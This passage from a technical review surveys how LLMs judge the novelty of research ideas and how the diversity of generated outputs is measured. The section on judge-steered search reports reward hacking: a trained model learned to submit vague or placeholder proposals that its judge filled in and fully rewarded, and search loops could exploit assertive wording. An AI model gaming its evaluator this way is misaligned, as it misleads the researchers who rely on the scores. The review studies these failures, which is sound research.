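The prompt has to define novelty, and definitions vary. *LigBench* (2026) asks the model for a score from 0 to 5, and its prompt mentions "eye-catching aspects" and methods not commonly seen in the field. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter main prompt. It casts the model as a senior conference reviewer, lists what counts as novel, such as a new approach or a non-trivial combination of known ones, and warns against giving credit for common methods strung together.

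The pointwise format also requires a threshold for calling an idea novel. The pairwise format avoids this, but a model may favour whichever idea comes first. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore asked about each pair three times in each order, and the idea with more of the six votes won. A judge that always chose the first idea would split its votes evenly, which counts as a tie. The designer must decide whether to score a tie as a failure or as half a success. Other choices include whether to supply related papers and how much reasoning to allow before the verdict.

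### Labels from peer reviews

To compare these choices, Sternlicht and colleagues needed ideas whose novelty was already known. They had Claude Opus 4.6 search reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 for passages that explicitly praised or disputed a paper's originality. A human annotator agreed with its reading of 47 of 50 passages.

The high-novelty pool contains 154 accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their research area. Most reviewers of each paper praised its originality and none disputed it. The low-novelty pool contains 145 rejected papers from the bottom tenth, with the opposite pattern of comments. The judges saw only the abstracts, without experimental results.

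Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* explains that the team used the text of the reviews because papers are also accepted or rejected for reasons other than novelty. But the selection rules admitted only accepted papers to the first pool and only rejected papers to the second, so those other reasons still affect which pool a paper is in. A judge could therefore score well by recognising good papers, even if it couldn't assess novelty.

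A second set pairs each of the 154 high-novelty papers with an idea written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only a research area and an instruction to propose something novel, with no literature or feedback. Sternlicht and colleagues assume that each generated idea is less novel than the paper it is paired with. They call this a weak label because it is based on how the ideas were produced, and nobody checked every idea.

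As a partial check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. Claude Opus 4.6 had misjudged 25 of these pairs, which made them the most likely to be mislabelled. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This makes widespread mislabelling unlikely, although it is one person's opinion and the professor may have recognised the style of AI writing.

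### One deleted sentence

The table shows how often six judges chose the human idea from the 154 mixed pairs, with ties counted as failures.

| Percentage correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 40 | 63 | 86 | 63 | 76 | 78 |
| Main prompt without its warnings | 18 | 48 | 81 | 53 | 64 | 68 |
| "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | 60 | 92 | 100 | 79 | 82 | 94 |
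| "Which is novel?" | 36 | 58 | 73 | 56 | 76 | 41 |
| Main prompt with five related abstracts | 52 | 79 | 86 | 63 | 75 | 73 |

The third prompt states that reviewers for a top AI conference found one of the ideas novel and the other not, and the judge must identify which is which. The fourth omits the statement about reviewers, and the judge must identify which idea is novel. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 93.5% with the third prompt and 40.9% with the fourth.

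This shows that the judge is unstable even if the labels are wrong. GPT-5.4 chose the human idea in 144 pairs with the third prompt and in 63 with the fourth, so at least 81 of its verdicts must have changed. In general, if a judge has accuracies A₁ and A₂ on the same pairs,

share of verdicts that changed ≥ |A₁ − A₂|

The actual number was 86, or 55.8%. Correcting a label would alter the accuracies but not the number of changed verdicts.

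One objection is that the two prompts set different tasks. A judge told that reviewers assessed both ideas could get the right answer by identifying the AI-generated one, which no reviewer saw. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score may partly reflect this. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore rewrote all the ideas in the same two-part format, and GPT-5.4's gap between the prompts grew to 68 points. This makes writing style an unlikely explanation, but the judge could still have recognised typical AI content. Whatever the explanation, a designer could reasonably choose either prompt, and the choice would reverse many verdicts.

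Testing on human-written papers alone would not have revealed the problem. On those papers, GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points after the same change of prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 21, so GPT-5.4 looked like the steadier judge.

How ties are scored can also change a comparison. With the fourth prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 58% and GPT-5.2 scores 76% on the mixed pairs if ties count as failures, but 77% and 78% if each tie counts as half correct.

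### Why more papers and more reasoning helped little

Giving the judges five related abstracts clearly helped two of the six on the mixed pairs and did little for the others. To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten pointwise cases in which GPT-5.4 was consistently right without the abstracts and consistently wrong with them. In some of these cases, the model matched each part of an idea to a different paper and dismissed a combination that reviewers had called new, a mistake that claim-based metrics can also make.

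In other cases, the abstracts made a weak idea look new. One generated idea was to link taste and smell with images, language and sound. GPT-5.4 described it as a broad combination of known components when it didn't have the abstracts, but as novel when it did, on the grounds that none of the five papers covered all of it. The prompt's instruction to judge novelty relative to the papers provided probably encouraged this error.

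Sternlicht and colleagues measured pointwise performance by macro-F1. For each class, such as "novel",

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of ideas placed in the class that belong there, and R is the share of ideas belonging there that the judge found. Macro-F1 is the average over the classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web search, scored 78 on the mixed set. That was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, at ten times the cost. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low cost the other judges at most 7 points and sometimes improved their scores.

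The cheapest version of a simple prompt beat two purpose-built judges running on the same models by 8 to 29 points. The judges were The AI Scientist's novelty check, which searches the literature repeatedly, and Idea Novelty Checker, which retrieves and ranks papers before deciding. With Claude Opus 4.6, judging the 299 human ideas cost $77.91 using The AI Scientist's check and $2.43 using the simple prompt with low reasoning effort.

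The purpose-built judges may have lost partly because their thresholds for novelty differed from the reviewers'. Their published scores imply that, when running on GPT-5.4, Idea Novelty Checker labelled about 86% of the human ideas novel and The AI Scientist's check about 12%. The simple prompt asked for a conference reviewer's verdict, which is closer to what the labels measure. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how well each judge agrees with reviewers, but weaker evidence of how well it finds earlier work.

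### Comparing two idea generators

Papers about idea generators often use a novelty judge to show that one system's ideas are more novel than another's. Sternlicht and colleagues set up similar comparisons by pairing ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with ideas from GPT-5.1. Nobody knows which idea in each pair is more novel, so the researchers counted how many verdicts changed when the prompt changed.

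Using a different prompt changed between 13% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts, and a quarter to a third on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.5's ideas won 38% of comparisons under one prompt and 67% under another, so a paper could report either result depending on the prompt it used.

The overall win rate moved much less with the GPT judges, by at most 7 points, because many of the changed verdicts cancelled out. Such a judge might compare two generators fairly consistently over many ideas, but a search loop that keeps or discards individual ideas would still depend on the unstable verdicts.

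### Middling scores for almost everything

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark that tests how a judge uses a rating scale, which pairwise tests do not show. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. The judge receives an idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers that the original paper cited, then scores the idea from 1 (everything in it already exists) to 5 (highly innovative). The correct score comes from the reviewers' average novelty rating, and the benchmark includes only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed.

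The best of seven models, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of 17.2, lower than the 18.5 or so expected from choosing among the five scores at random. No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas whose true score was 1. Most of the models' scores were 3 or 4, and Schopf and Färber conclude that the models try to find some novelty in every idea. GPT-5's average error was 0.93 points, while a program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 0.86.

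In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) found the same problem in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, with a best macro-F1 of 17.1. They then trained a small classifier to predict the score from the internal activity of open models at the end of their reasoning. This gave a macro-F1 of 20.0 to 25.2, and they take this as a sign that the models' internal judgments are better than the ones they output. However, random guesses that use each score as often as it occurs in the data would get about 20, so much of the improvement may come from using the whole scale.

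The models' written reasons were better than their scores. By the benchmark's measure, GPT-5 covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Fewer than 1% of its own points lacked support in the text. These figures probably overstate GPT-5's performance, because another language model matched the points and the benchmark excluded ideas whose reviews relied on papers the judge wouldn't see. They still suggest that a model can describe an overlap when it is given the relevant paper.

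Researchers still use this kind of score. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) rates generated ideas with the RINoBench prompt, though it also checks the judge against the benchmark.

### Where judges and experts disagree

A judge can also have a consistent preference that experts don't share. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) built the benchmark RQ-Bench by using language models to reconstruct 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers (*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*). Six models then read earlier papers that had influenced the work and wrote five questions of their own. Two LLM judges rated all the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

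When the judges rated each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the human paper's in 27% of cases. When they saw the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49%. Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing the source of each question.

| Which question is less obvious? | GPT-5.5's | The human paper's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
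| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The winner's curse favours GPT-5.5 in the judges' ratings, because the human question was compared with the best of five. The experts also agreed on only 60% of pairs, and low agreement was a problem in *TASTE* too. Still, both experts preferred the human questions overall, while both judges preferred GPT-5.5's.

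The experts found many generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges about this directly, the judges rated the human question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of pairs. These ratings matched Expert 1's choices on non-obviousness 72% to 76% of the time. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the judges had overlooked narrowness.

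That evidence is weaker than it looks. Expert 1 and the judges all chose the human question most of the time, so they would have agreed on 66% to 71% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. Expert 2 agreed with the judges on 46% to 50% of pairs, which is no better than chance. A revised prompt also made Gemini 3.1 Pro write broader questions, yet the experts still preferred the human ones in 62% and 56% of pairs. Narrowness may explain part of this preference, but probably not all of it.

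In Sternlicht and colleagues' main test, by contrast, most judges favoured the human ideas. These ideas came from top-rated papers and were compared with ideas from a model given nothing to read, whereas GPT-5.5 was given the background papers. Correcting for a general bias towards AI ideas could therefore make some comparisons worse.

### Abstracts that claim to be new

Judges may also respond to an author's claim of novelty without checking it. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 99,245 journal articles submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national research assessment. ChatGPT had scored the articles from their titles and abstracts on the assessment's scale of 1 to 4. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of 282 three-word phrases that the researchers had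 compiled as signals of novelty, such as "a novel approach" and "the first time".

Those abstracts scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on average in each of the four broad subject groups. ChatGPT also scored originality, significance and rigour separately, and the difference was largest for originality in 30 of 34 fields. In the health and life sciences, for example, the difference was 0.116 points for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour.

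This pattern would appear if ChatGPT gave articles higher scores for using the phrases, but also if researchers with more original work used them more often. Abstract length may contribute too, because a long abstract has more room for them and may score higher anyway. Expert scores for each article could have helped separate these explanations, but the assessment had deleted them, so Kousha and Thelwall could use only department averages. Relative to the department average, articles with the phrases ranked higher under ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 fields, but this still doesn't show that the wording caused the difference.

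Experiments that change only a paper's wording are better evidence that wording affects scores. In one that Kousha and Thelwall describe, language models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. AI reviewers generally gave higher scores to the assertive versions and lower scores to the cautious ones, though the size of the effect varied between models. Most such experiments used machine-learning papers, so the effect may differ in other fields.

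### What happens when a judge steers the search

A search loop would tend to exploit such effects, for example by keeping more ideas with assertive wording. If most ideas receive a 3 or 4, the choice between them may depend on small differences that have little to do with novelty.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) describe what a model can learn from a faulty judge. They trained a model to propose solutions to research questions taken from published papers. Because they thought language models detect similarity better than novelty, they had the judge decide only whether a proposal matched the method in the source paper's abstract.

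Even with this simpler task, the model learned to write overlong or vague proposals, and sometimes wrote only a placeholder such as "... the answer part ...". The judge's prompt included the question and the abstract, so the judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning and gave the model full reward because that idea matched the abstract.

On 177 examples labelled by experts, about 15% of the proposals the original judge accepted were not real matches. Salimi and colleagues replaced that judge with several agents that debate each proposal, which reduced the figure to zero. That result is probably optimistic, because they had tried more than fifty prompts and assessed their changes on the same examples. Further training could also produce hacks that the examples don't contain.

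*DeepInnovator* (2026) uses one model to comment on ideas and another to reward them, so that the generator can't earn rewards by repeating the comments. The generator could still learn to exploit faults in the reward model. Even without training, a model that repeatedly revises its work in response to a judge can keep raising its score while the quality of the work falls, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

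A novelty judge can still help compare two generators if researchers use several reasonable prompts, present each pair in both orders and report ties. They should also test the judge on generated ideas that experts have assessed. If the winner depends on the prompt, the comparison hasn't established which system's ideas are more novel. Agreement between prompts or judges isn't enough to establish it either, since both judges in RQ-Bench disagreed with the experts in the same direction.

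The safest use is to have the model name a specific earlier paper and explain the overlap, which a person can then check. OpenNovelty, which did well in Liu and Zhai's tests, works much like this. If the model finds no such paper, someone who knows the field still needs to search for one.

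## What diversity means and how it is measured

Diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another, so a single output can't be diverse, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out. Novelty is how much an output differs from earlier work. A judge could therefore correctly rate a hundred ideas as novel even if they were all versions of the same one. A set can also be diverse without containing anything new, for example if it consists of ten rediscoveries from ten branches of physics.

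Variety is useful because the top-scoring output may fail for a reason the score doesn't measure. Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, give the example of a search for materials that store toxic gases. The best candidate in a simulation may be impossible to make, and close variants probably share the problem.

### What counts as different

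Every measure of diversity depends on a rule for how much two outputs differ. The rule can compare their wording, their code, their behaviour or the ideas behind them. For example, four programs might all be meant to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. Program 1 adds them one at a time in a loop. Program 2 is the same loop with different variable names. Program 3 uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. Program 4 is Program 1 with a bug that makes it stop one number early.

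| What the rule compares | Programs that count as the same | Number of different programs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | None | 4 |
| Structure of the code, ignoring names | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Output | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Underlying method | 1, 2 and 4 | 2 |

The last two rules give the same count but group the programs differently. Someone testing the software would care about the outputs, while someone looking for new approaches would care about the methods.

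The choice of diversity measure can reverse a comparison between models. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, described the inputs for 108 programming tasks, left each model's program free to compute anything from them, and collected 32 programs per task. Some models had been preference-tuned, meaning trained further towards answers that people prefer or a reward model scores highly. Their programs varied less in wording and code structure than those of models trained only on example answers, but more of them ran without errors and behaved differently from one another.

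Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that, in evolutionary search, the best designs for very different behaviours may have a lot in common, so a wide spread of behaviours need not come from a wide spread of designs. For text, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) separates diversity of form from diversity of content, and counts content as diverse only if the sentences address the same input. By that standard, ten research proposals that don't address the question would not count as diverse in content.

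### Distances, thresholds and grids

The most common measure is the average distance between two outputs. For n outputs, with d_ij for the distance between outputs i and j,

mean pairwise distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d_ij, over all pairs i < j

The mean distance between pairs of outputs can be higher for two pairs of copies than for four different outputs. Suppose each output is a point on a line from 0 to 1. In the set 0, 0, 1, 1, four of the six pairs are 1 apart and the other two pairs are identical outputs, so the mean is 4/6, or 0.67. In the evenly spread set 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, three pairs are 1/3 apart, two are 2/3 apart and one is 1 apart, so the mean is 0.56.

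Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show the same fault with 16 points in a unit square. Placing four points in each corner gives a mean pairwise distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a regular four-by-four grid gives 0.71. A search that maximised this measure would move its candidates to the extremes and leave the middle empty.

A second approach counts distinct items. The user picks a threshold t, and the count is the size of the largest group in which every two outputs are more than t apart. With t = 0.3, the clumped set on the line has two distinct items and the spread set has four. With t = 0.4, both have two, so the choice of threshold can hide the difference.

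Finding the largest group can take impractically long for a big set. A quicker method goes through the outputs in order and keeps each one that is far enough from those already kept, but the number it keeps depends on the order. For the points 0, 1/3 and 2/3 with t = 0.4, it keeps two if it starts at 0 and only one if it starts at 1/3.

Coverage uses a grid instead. The user chooses a few features, divides each into intervals and computes

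coverage = (cells containing at least one output) / (cells that an output could fill)

With the line divided into four equal cells, the clumped set covers 50% of the cells and the spread set covers 100%. Results near the edges of cells can be arbitrary. The points 0.49 and 0.51 fill two cells, while 0.51 and 0.74 fill only one, even though they are much further apart. Grids also become unmanageable as features are added. With ten intervals per feature, two features need 100 cells and 16 features need ten quadrillion.

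### The Vendi Score

Ecologists often express diversity as an effective number of species. A forest with two equally common species has an effective number of 2, while a forest where 99% of the trees are one species has an effective number close to 1. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) extended this idea to items that have not been sorted into categories.

The calculation starts with a table K of similarities between all n outputs, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1, provided the similarity function meets a technical condition. Eigenvalues measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in particular directions. If every two outputs are either exact copies or completely different, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the share of the set that each group of copies makes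 up. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For three copies of one item plus one different item, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is exp(0.562), or about 1.75. For two copies each of two different items, the eigenvalues are both 0.5, and the score is exactly 2. Both sets contain two different items, but the first scores lower because one item makes up three-quarters of it.

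The score also handles partial similarity. Two outputs with similarity s have eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Programs C and D in the parcel example have a similarity of 0.96, so keeping both gives a score of 1.10. C and E have a similarity of 0, so keeping those two gives a score of 2.

The table compares the measures on the two sets of points, using 1 minus the distance as the similarity for the Vendi Score.

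| Measure | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Distinct items, t = 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Distinct items, t = 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Coverage of four cells | 50% | 100% |
| Vendi Score | 2 | 2.72 |

Friedman and Dieng identify two more advantages of the Vendi Score over mean distance. The first appears in a large set made up of equal-sized groups of identical items, where different groups have nothing in common. Increasing the number of groups from two to four to eight doubles the Vendi Score each time, while the mean distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. The Vendi Score also responds to combinations of features. Suppose each research proposal applies a method to a dataset, and two proposals have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. A set with all four combinations of two methods and two datasets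 scores 2.83, while a set with two copies of "method A on dataset 1" and two of "method B on dataset 2" scores 2. Both sets have a mean pairwise distance of 0.67.

### Where the Vendi Score fails

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for diversity measures that compare sets of equal size. A measure should rise whenever the distance between any two outputs rises, fall when a copy replaces a unique output, and change without jumps. None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two measures that do, but these are practical to compute only for small sets.

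The Vendi Score can break the first requirement. In one example with three embeddings and cosine similarity, moving one embedding further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) state in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that Vendi scores satisfy a list of axioms that would rule this out, but the counterexample is correct. In an extreme case, two embeddings that point in opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1, which gives eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 1, the same as for two identical embeddings. A similarity function that never goes below 0 avoids this extreme case.

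The standard score also gives little weight to rare items. Pasarkar and Dieng therefore define a family of scores with an adjustable order q:

Vendi Score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)), over the non-zero eigenvalues

The standard score is the limit as q approaches 1. Suppose 97 of 100 outputs are copies of one idea, and the other three share nothing with it or each other.

| Order q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
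|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3.25 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. But low orders magnify even trivial differences. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.99 score 1.03 at order 1 but 1.67 at order 0.1. A low order is therefore safer when the similarity function already ignores such differences.

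### Novelty search

Some search loops use diversity to choose parents. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes novelty search, which ignores the goal of the search altogether. It represents each candidate by a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers recording what the candidate does. The candidate's score is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones. Density metrics compute the same average for papers.

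Candidates with high scores become parents, and those above a set threshold also enter the archive. Novelty search compares candidates only with others from the same search, not with the published literature, so a well-known solution can still score high.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. An ordinary search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal, while novelty search used only the robot's final position as its descriptor. In a hard maze with dead ends near the goal, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. The ordinary search succeeded in 3 of 40, and choosing parents at random succeeded in 4. Robots that stopped in a dead end near the goal scored well, so the ordinary search kept building on them, even though the way out led through positions with worse scores.

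The success depended on the choice of descriptor, though the descriptor didn't have to be precise. Recording 200 positions along the route worked about as well as recording only the last one, and so did rounding the final position to a fairly coarse grid. But when the descriptor was the distance to the goal, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in very different parts of the maze can be the same distance from the goal, so the search could overlook one that had found a promising route.

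### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, one of the methods behind AlphaEvolve's program database, uses both quality and diversity. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a search for fast robots of every size. The user chooses two features, such as height and weight, and divides them into a grid. The search then runs as follows:

1. It generates some random designs and measures the speed, height and weight of each.
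2. It puts each design in the matching cell and keeps only the fastest one there.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the design in it.
4. It measures the copy and finds the matching cell, which may be a different one.
5. If that cell is empty or contains a slower design, the copy takes the place.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the time or computing budget runs out.

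A tall, heavy robot does not compete with a short, light one. In the parcel example, program E could be kept alongside the higher-scoring C if the two fell into different cells. D would probably fall into the same cell as C and would not replace it, because their scores are equal.

In preliminary experiments, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns, using connection cost and modularity as the features that define the grid. MAP-Elites covered more of the grid than three other methods and also found the best single network, even though one of the others searched only for high performance. Good networks often had ancestors in distant parts of the grid, so keeping mediocre designs seems to have provided useful intermediate steps.

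Random sampling came second on coverage, ahead of the ordinary evolutionary search. A cell counts as filled no matter how bad the design in it is, so coverage alone can make an aimless search look productive.

### Scores that join quality and diversity

The QD score (for quality-diversity), which Pugh and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds up the quality of the best solution in each cell:

QD score = Σ (highest quality in the cell), over all filled cells

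Ten cells with a quality of 0.5 each have the same total score, 5, as five cells with a quality of 1.0 each. A laboratory that can test only five candidates would want the second set, but one that expects most candidates to fail for reasons unrelated to their scores might want the first. Quality values should not be negative, because filling a new cell with a negative value lowers the total.

Nguyen and Dieng avoid the grid by multiplying the average quality by the Vendi Score:

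quality-weighted Vendi Score = (average quality) × (Vendi Score)

*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design* also considers multiplying each similarity in the table by the qualities of the two outputs, but this doesn't work because the entropy of the table's eigenvalues need not rise when its entries do. In the paper's tests, searches guided by the quality-weighted Vendi Score made 70% to 170% more effective discoveries than other methods. The paper counted discoveries with a Vendi Score, however, so the measure favoured searches designed around it.

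The weighted score gives the same tie. Ten completely different outputs with a quality of 0.5 score 0.5 × 10 = 5, and five with a quality of 1.0 score 1 × 5 = 5. The two measures differ when a set contains poor copies. Adding a copy with a quality of 0.1 to the set of five leaves the QD score at 5 but lowers the weighted Vendi Score to 0.85 × 4.76 = 4.05. The QD score therefore suits an archive where a program can ignore poor copies, and the weighted Vendi Score suits a list that people have to read in full.

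A third option is the soft QD score of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*. Each solution n has a quality fₙ and a position bₙ in the space of behaviours, and contributes less to behaviours further away. The value at any behaviour b is

v(b) = max over n of fₙ · exp(−|b − bₙ|² / 2σ²)

and the soft QD score is the integral of v over the whole space. The user sets the width σ, which takes the place of the cell size. A copy adds nothing, and a better or different solution never lowers the score. Ten distant solutions at 0.5 still tie with five at 1.0, so this formula doesn't settle the choice either. The remedy is to report quality and diversity separately as well, for example as the number of cells above several quality levels. In this example, ten cells against five reach 0.4, and none against five reach 0.8.

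Computing the integral is hard when there are many features, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis optimise an approximation. Apart from a constant, it is the sum of all qualities minus a penalty for each pair of similar solutions. For three identical solutions with a quality of 1, this gives 3 − 3 = 0, although the exact score is the same as it would be for just one of them. The approximation becomes more accurate as solutions spread out. Their optimiser also requires quality and behaviour to change smoothly as numerical parameters are adjusted, which is rarely the case when editing program code.

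In one experiment by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, where the task was to reproduce a picture using coloured circles, two diversity measures ranked two methods in opposite orders. Their own method had a higher Vendi Score than a rival method (5.49 against 3.93) but covered slightly fewer of the cells (5.68% against 5.85%). They explain that the rival found more solutions but packed them into a smaller region. It filled many neighbouring cells, but similar solutions add less to the Vendi Score.

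### Nonsense can look diverse

Random strings of letters have almost nothing in common, so they score well on any diversity measure that ignores quality. Shypula and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in stories written by models and rated by an LLM judge. With one prompt, stories by the untuned model Llama-3.1-8B scored 71 out of 100 for dissimilarity and 29 for quality, while those by a tuned version, Tulu-3.1-8B, scored 35 and 88.

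Their remedy is to give credit for a difference only between good outputs. For two stories with qualities V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, the effective distance is

V₁ · V₂ · (1 − similarity)

By this measure the tuned model scored 21 and the untuned model 6. The formula counts quality twice, so halving the quality of every story cuts the score to a quarter. If quality counted only once, the tuned model would still lead, by roughly 30 to 20.

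Shypula and colleagues measured the diversity of programs by dividing the number of different behaviours among working programs by the total number of programs. This avoids an LLM judge but requires test inputs and a safe place to run the code. A program counted as working if it finished without errors and returned something, so one that always returns 7 and another that always returns 8 would count as two valid, different programs. Excluding them would require writing a stricter test.

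They also define a pairwise version for sets of different sizes. As published, it counts a working program and a broken one as different, so 16 copies of one working program plus 16 broken programs would score 52%. This doesn't matter when every program in the set works, which is the case they needed the formula for.

### Larger samples change the score

Suppose a system can produce only ten ideas, all equally likely. Ten outputs will contain about 6.5 different ideas on average, so 65% of the outputs are distinct. A hundred outputs will contain nearly all ten ideas, but only 10% of the outputs are distinct. If we compare ten human proposals with a hundred AI proposals, either set could therefore appear more diverse, depending on whether we use the number of distinct ideas or their share of the proposals.

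The simplest remedy is to compare random samples of equal size, though this discards data and may miss rare ideas. The average over pairs doesn't need this correction. In the example, two random outputs differ 90% of the time whatever the sample size. But the average also gives high scores to clumped sets.

The Vendi Score can need a very large sample to settle. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, computed it for growing collections of photographs. With cosine similarity, the score had almost settled by 5,000 images, but with a Gaussian similarity, which falls off smoothly with distance, it was still rising at 20,000. Much larger samples are slow to score, because the standard calculation takes about eight times as long when the number of items doubles.

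Ospanov and Farnia propose keeping only the t largest eigenvalues and adding the same small amount to each so that they sum to 1 again. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to t, but the score cannot exceed t. Another option is the score of order 2, which stabilized with fewer than 10,000 images but has low sensitivity to rare ideas. In the example with 97 copies, this score was 1.06, although the set contained four ideas.

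### Embeddings and rewording

Distances between embeddings depend on the embedding model. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, a 2026 study of ways to get varied ideas from language models, used five diversity measures based on embeddings and warns that these measures are sensitive to the choice of model and to how the software groups similar items.

Repeating the calculation with a second embedding model is an easy check, but both models can share a fault. Shypula and colleagues tried two embedding models on code, and both rated an untuned model's programs as the most diverse even though far fewer of them worked. A better check is to have people label a sample of pairs as the same idea or different ones, then see whether the distances separate the two groups. This takes expert time, and the labels can also be wrong. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense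 Generation* cites evidence that people often confuse variety with quality.

Word-based measures are even easier to inflate, because a paraphrase changes the words but keeps the idea. In the story experiment, every combination of model and prompt scored between 96 and 99.5 out of 100 for variety of wording. The combination with the highest wording score had the lowest effective diversity, 2.4, largely because its stories were poor.

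Comparing programs by their outputs on a fixed set of inputs removes the effect of rewording. However, it treats programs as the same if they differ only on untested inputs or reach the same answer by different methods. For research ideas, a language model can rewrite each proposal in a common format or reduce it to its central claim before the comparison, but this may introduce errors or remove a detail that made two ideas different.

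### A search can exploit the descriptor

Lehman and Stanley showed how novelty search can fail when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then leave the maze and wander across open ground, where every new stopping place counted as new behaviour. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Ordinary search solved it in 2 of 100, so going back to rewarding progress toward the goal was not a solution.

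Similarly, a search for programs could fill new cells in a MAP-Elites grid by adding lines that do nothing, if code length is one of the grid's features. A descriptor based on what a program does is harder to fake, but it takes more compute because the system has to run every candidate.

Designers can also require a minimum quality before a candidate gets credit for being different. In the open maze, such a rule could exclude robots that leave the building. If the minimum is too high, the original problem returns, because the search discards the low-scoring candidates that lead to better ones.

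Another safeguard is to measure the final set's diversity with a descriptor the search never used, much as a held-out test measures quality. For example, if the search spread its programs out by length, the final check could compare which parcels they load first. This requires a second definition of what counts as different, and it works only if artificially varying the first feature doesn't also change the second.

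## How varied AI-generated research is compared with human research

The Stanford idea-writing agent of 2024 gave an early sign that AI-generated research ideas can lack variety. It wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 per topic remained after Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates (those with a cosine similarity above 0.8). If all 200 had been equally likely, the first 600 ideas would have included about 95% of them, and the other 3,400 would have added about ten.

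The count depends on the threshold. The study also had no human count to compare it with, because each of the 49 human writers supplied only one idea. Later studies compare large sets of AI ideas with published papers.

### Ideas from 155 research areas

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into research areas. They used 155 areas in 12 fields, on subjects ranging from pancreatic cancer to supply chains. In each run, a system read the titles and abstracts of five related papers and proposed a new idea.

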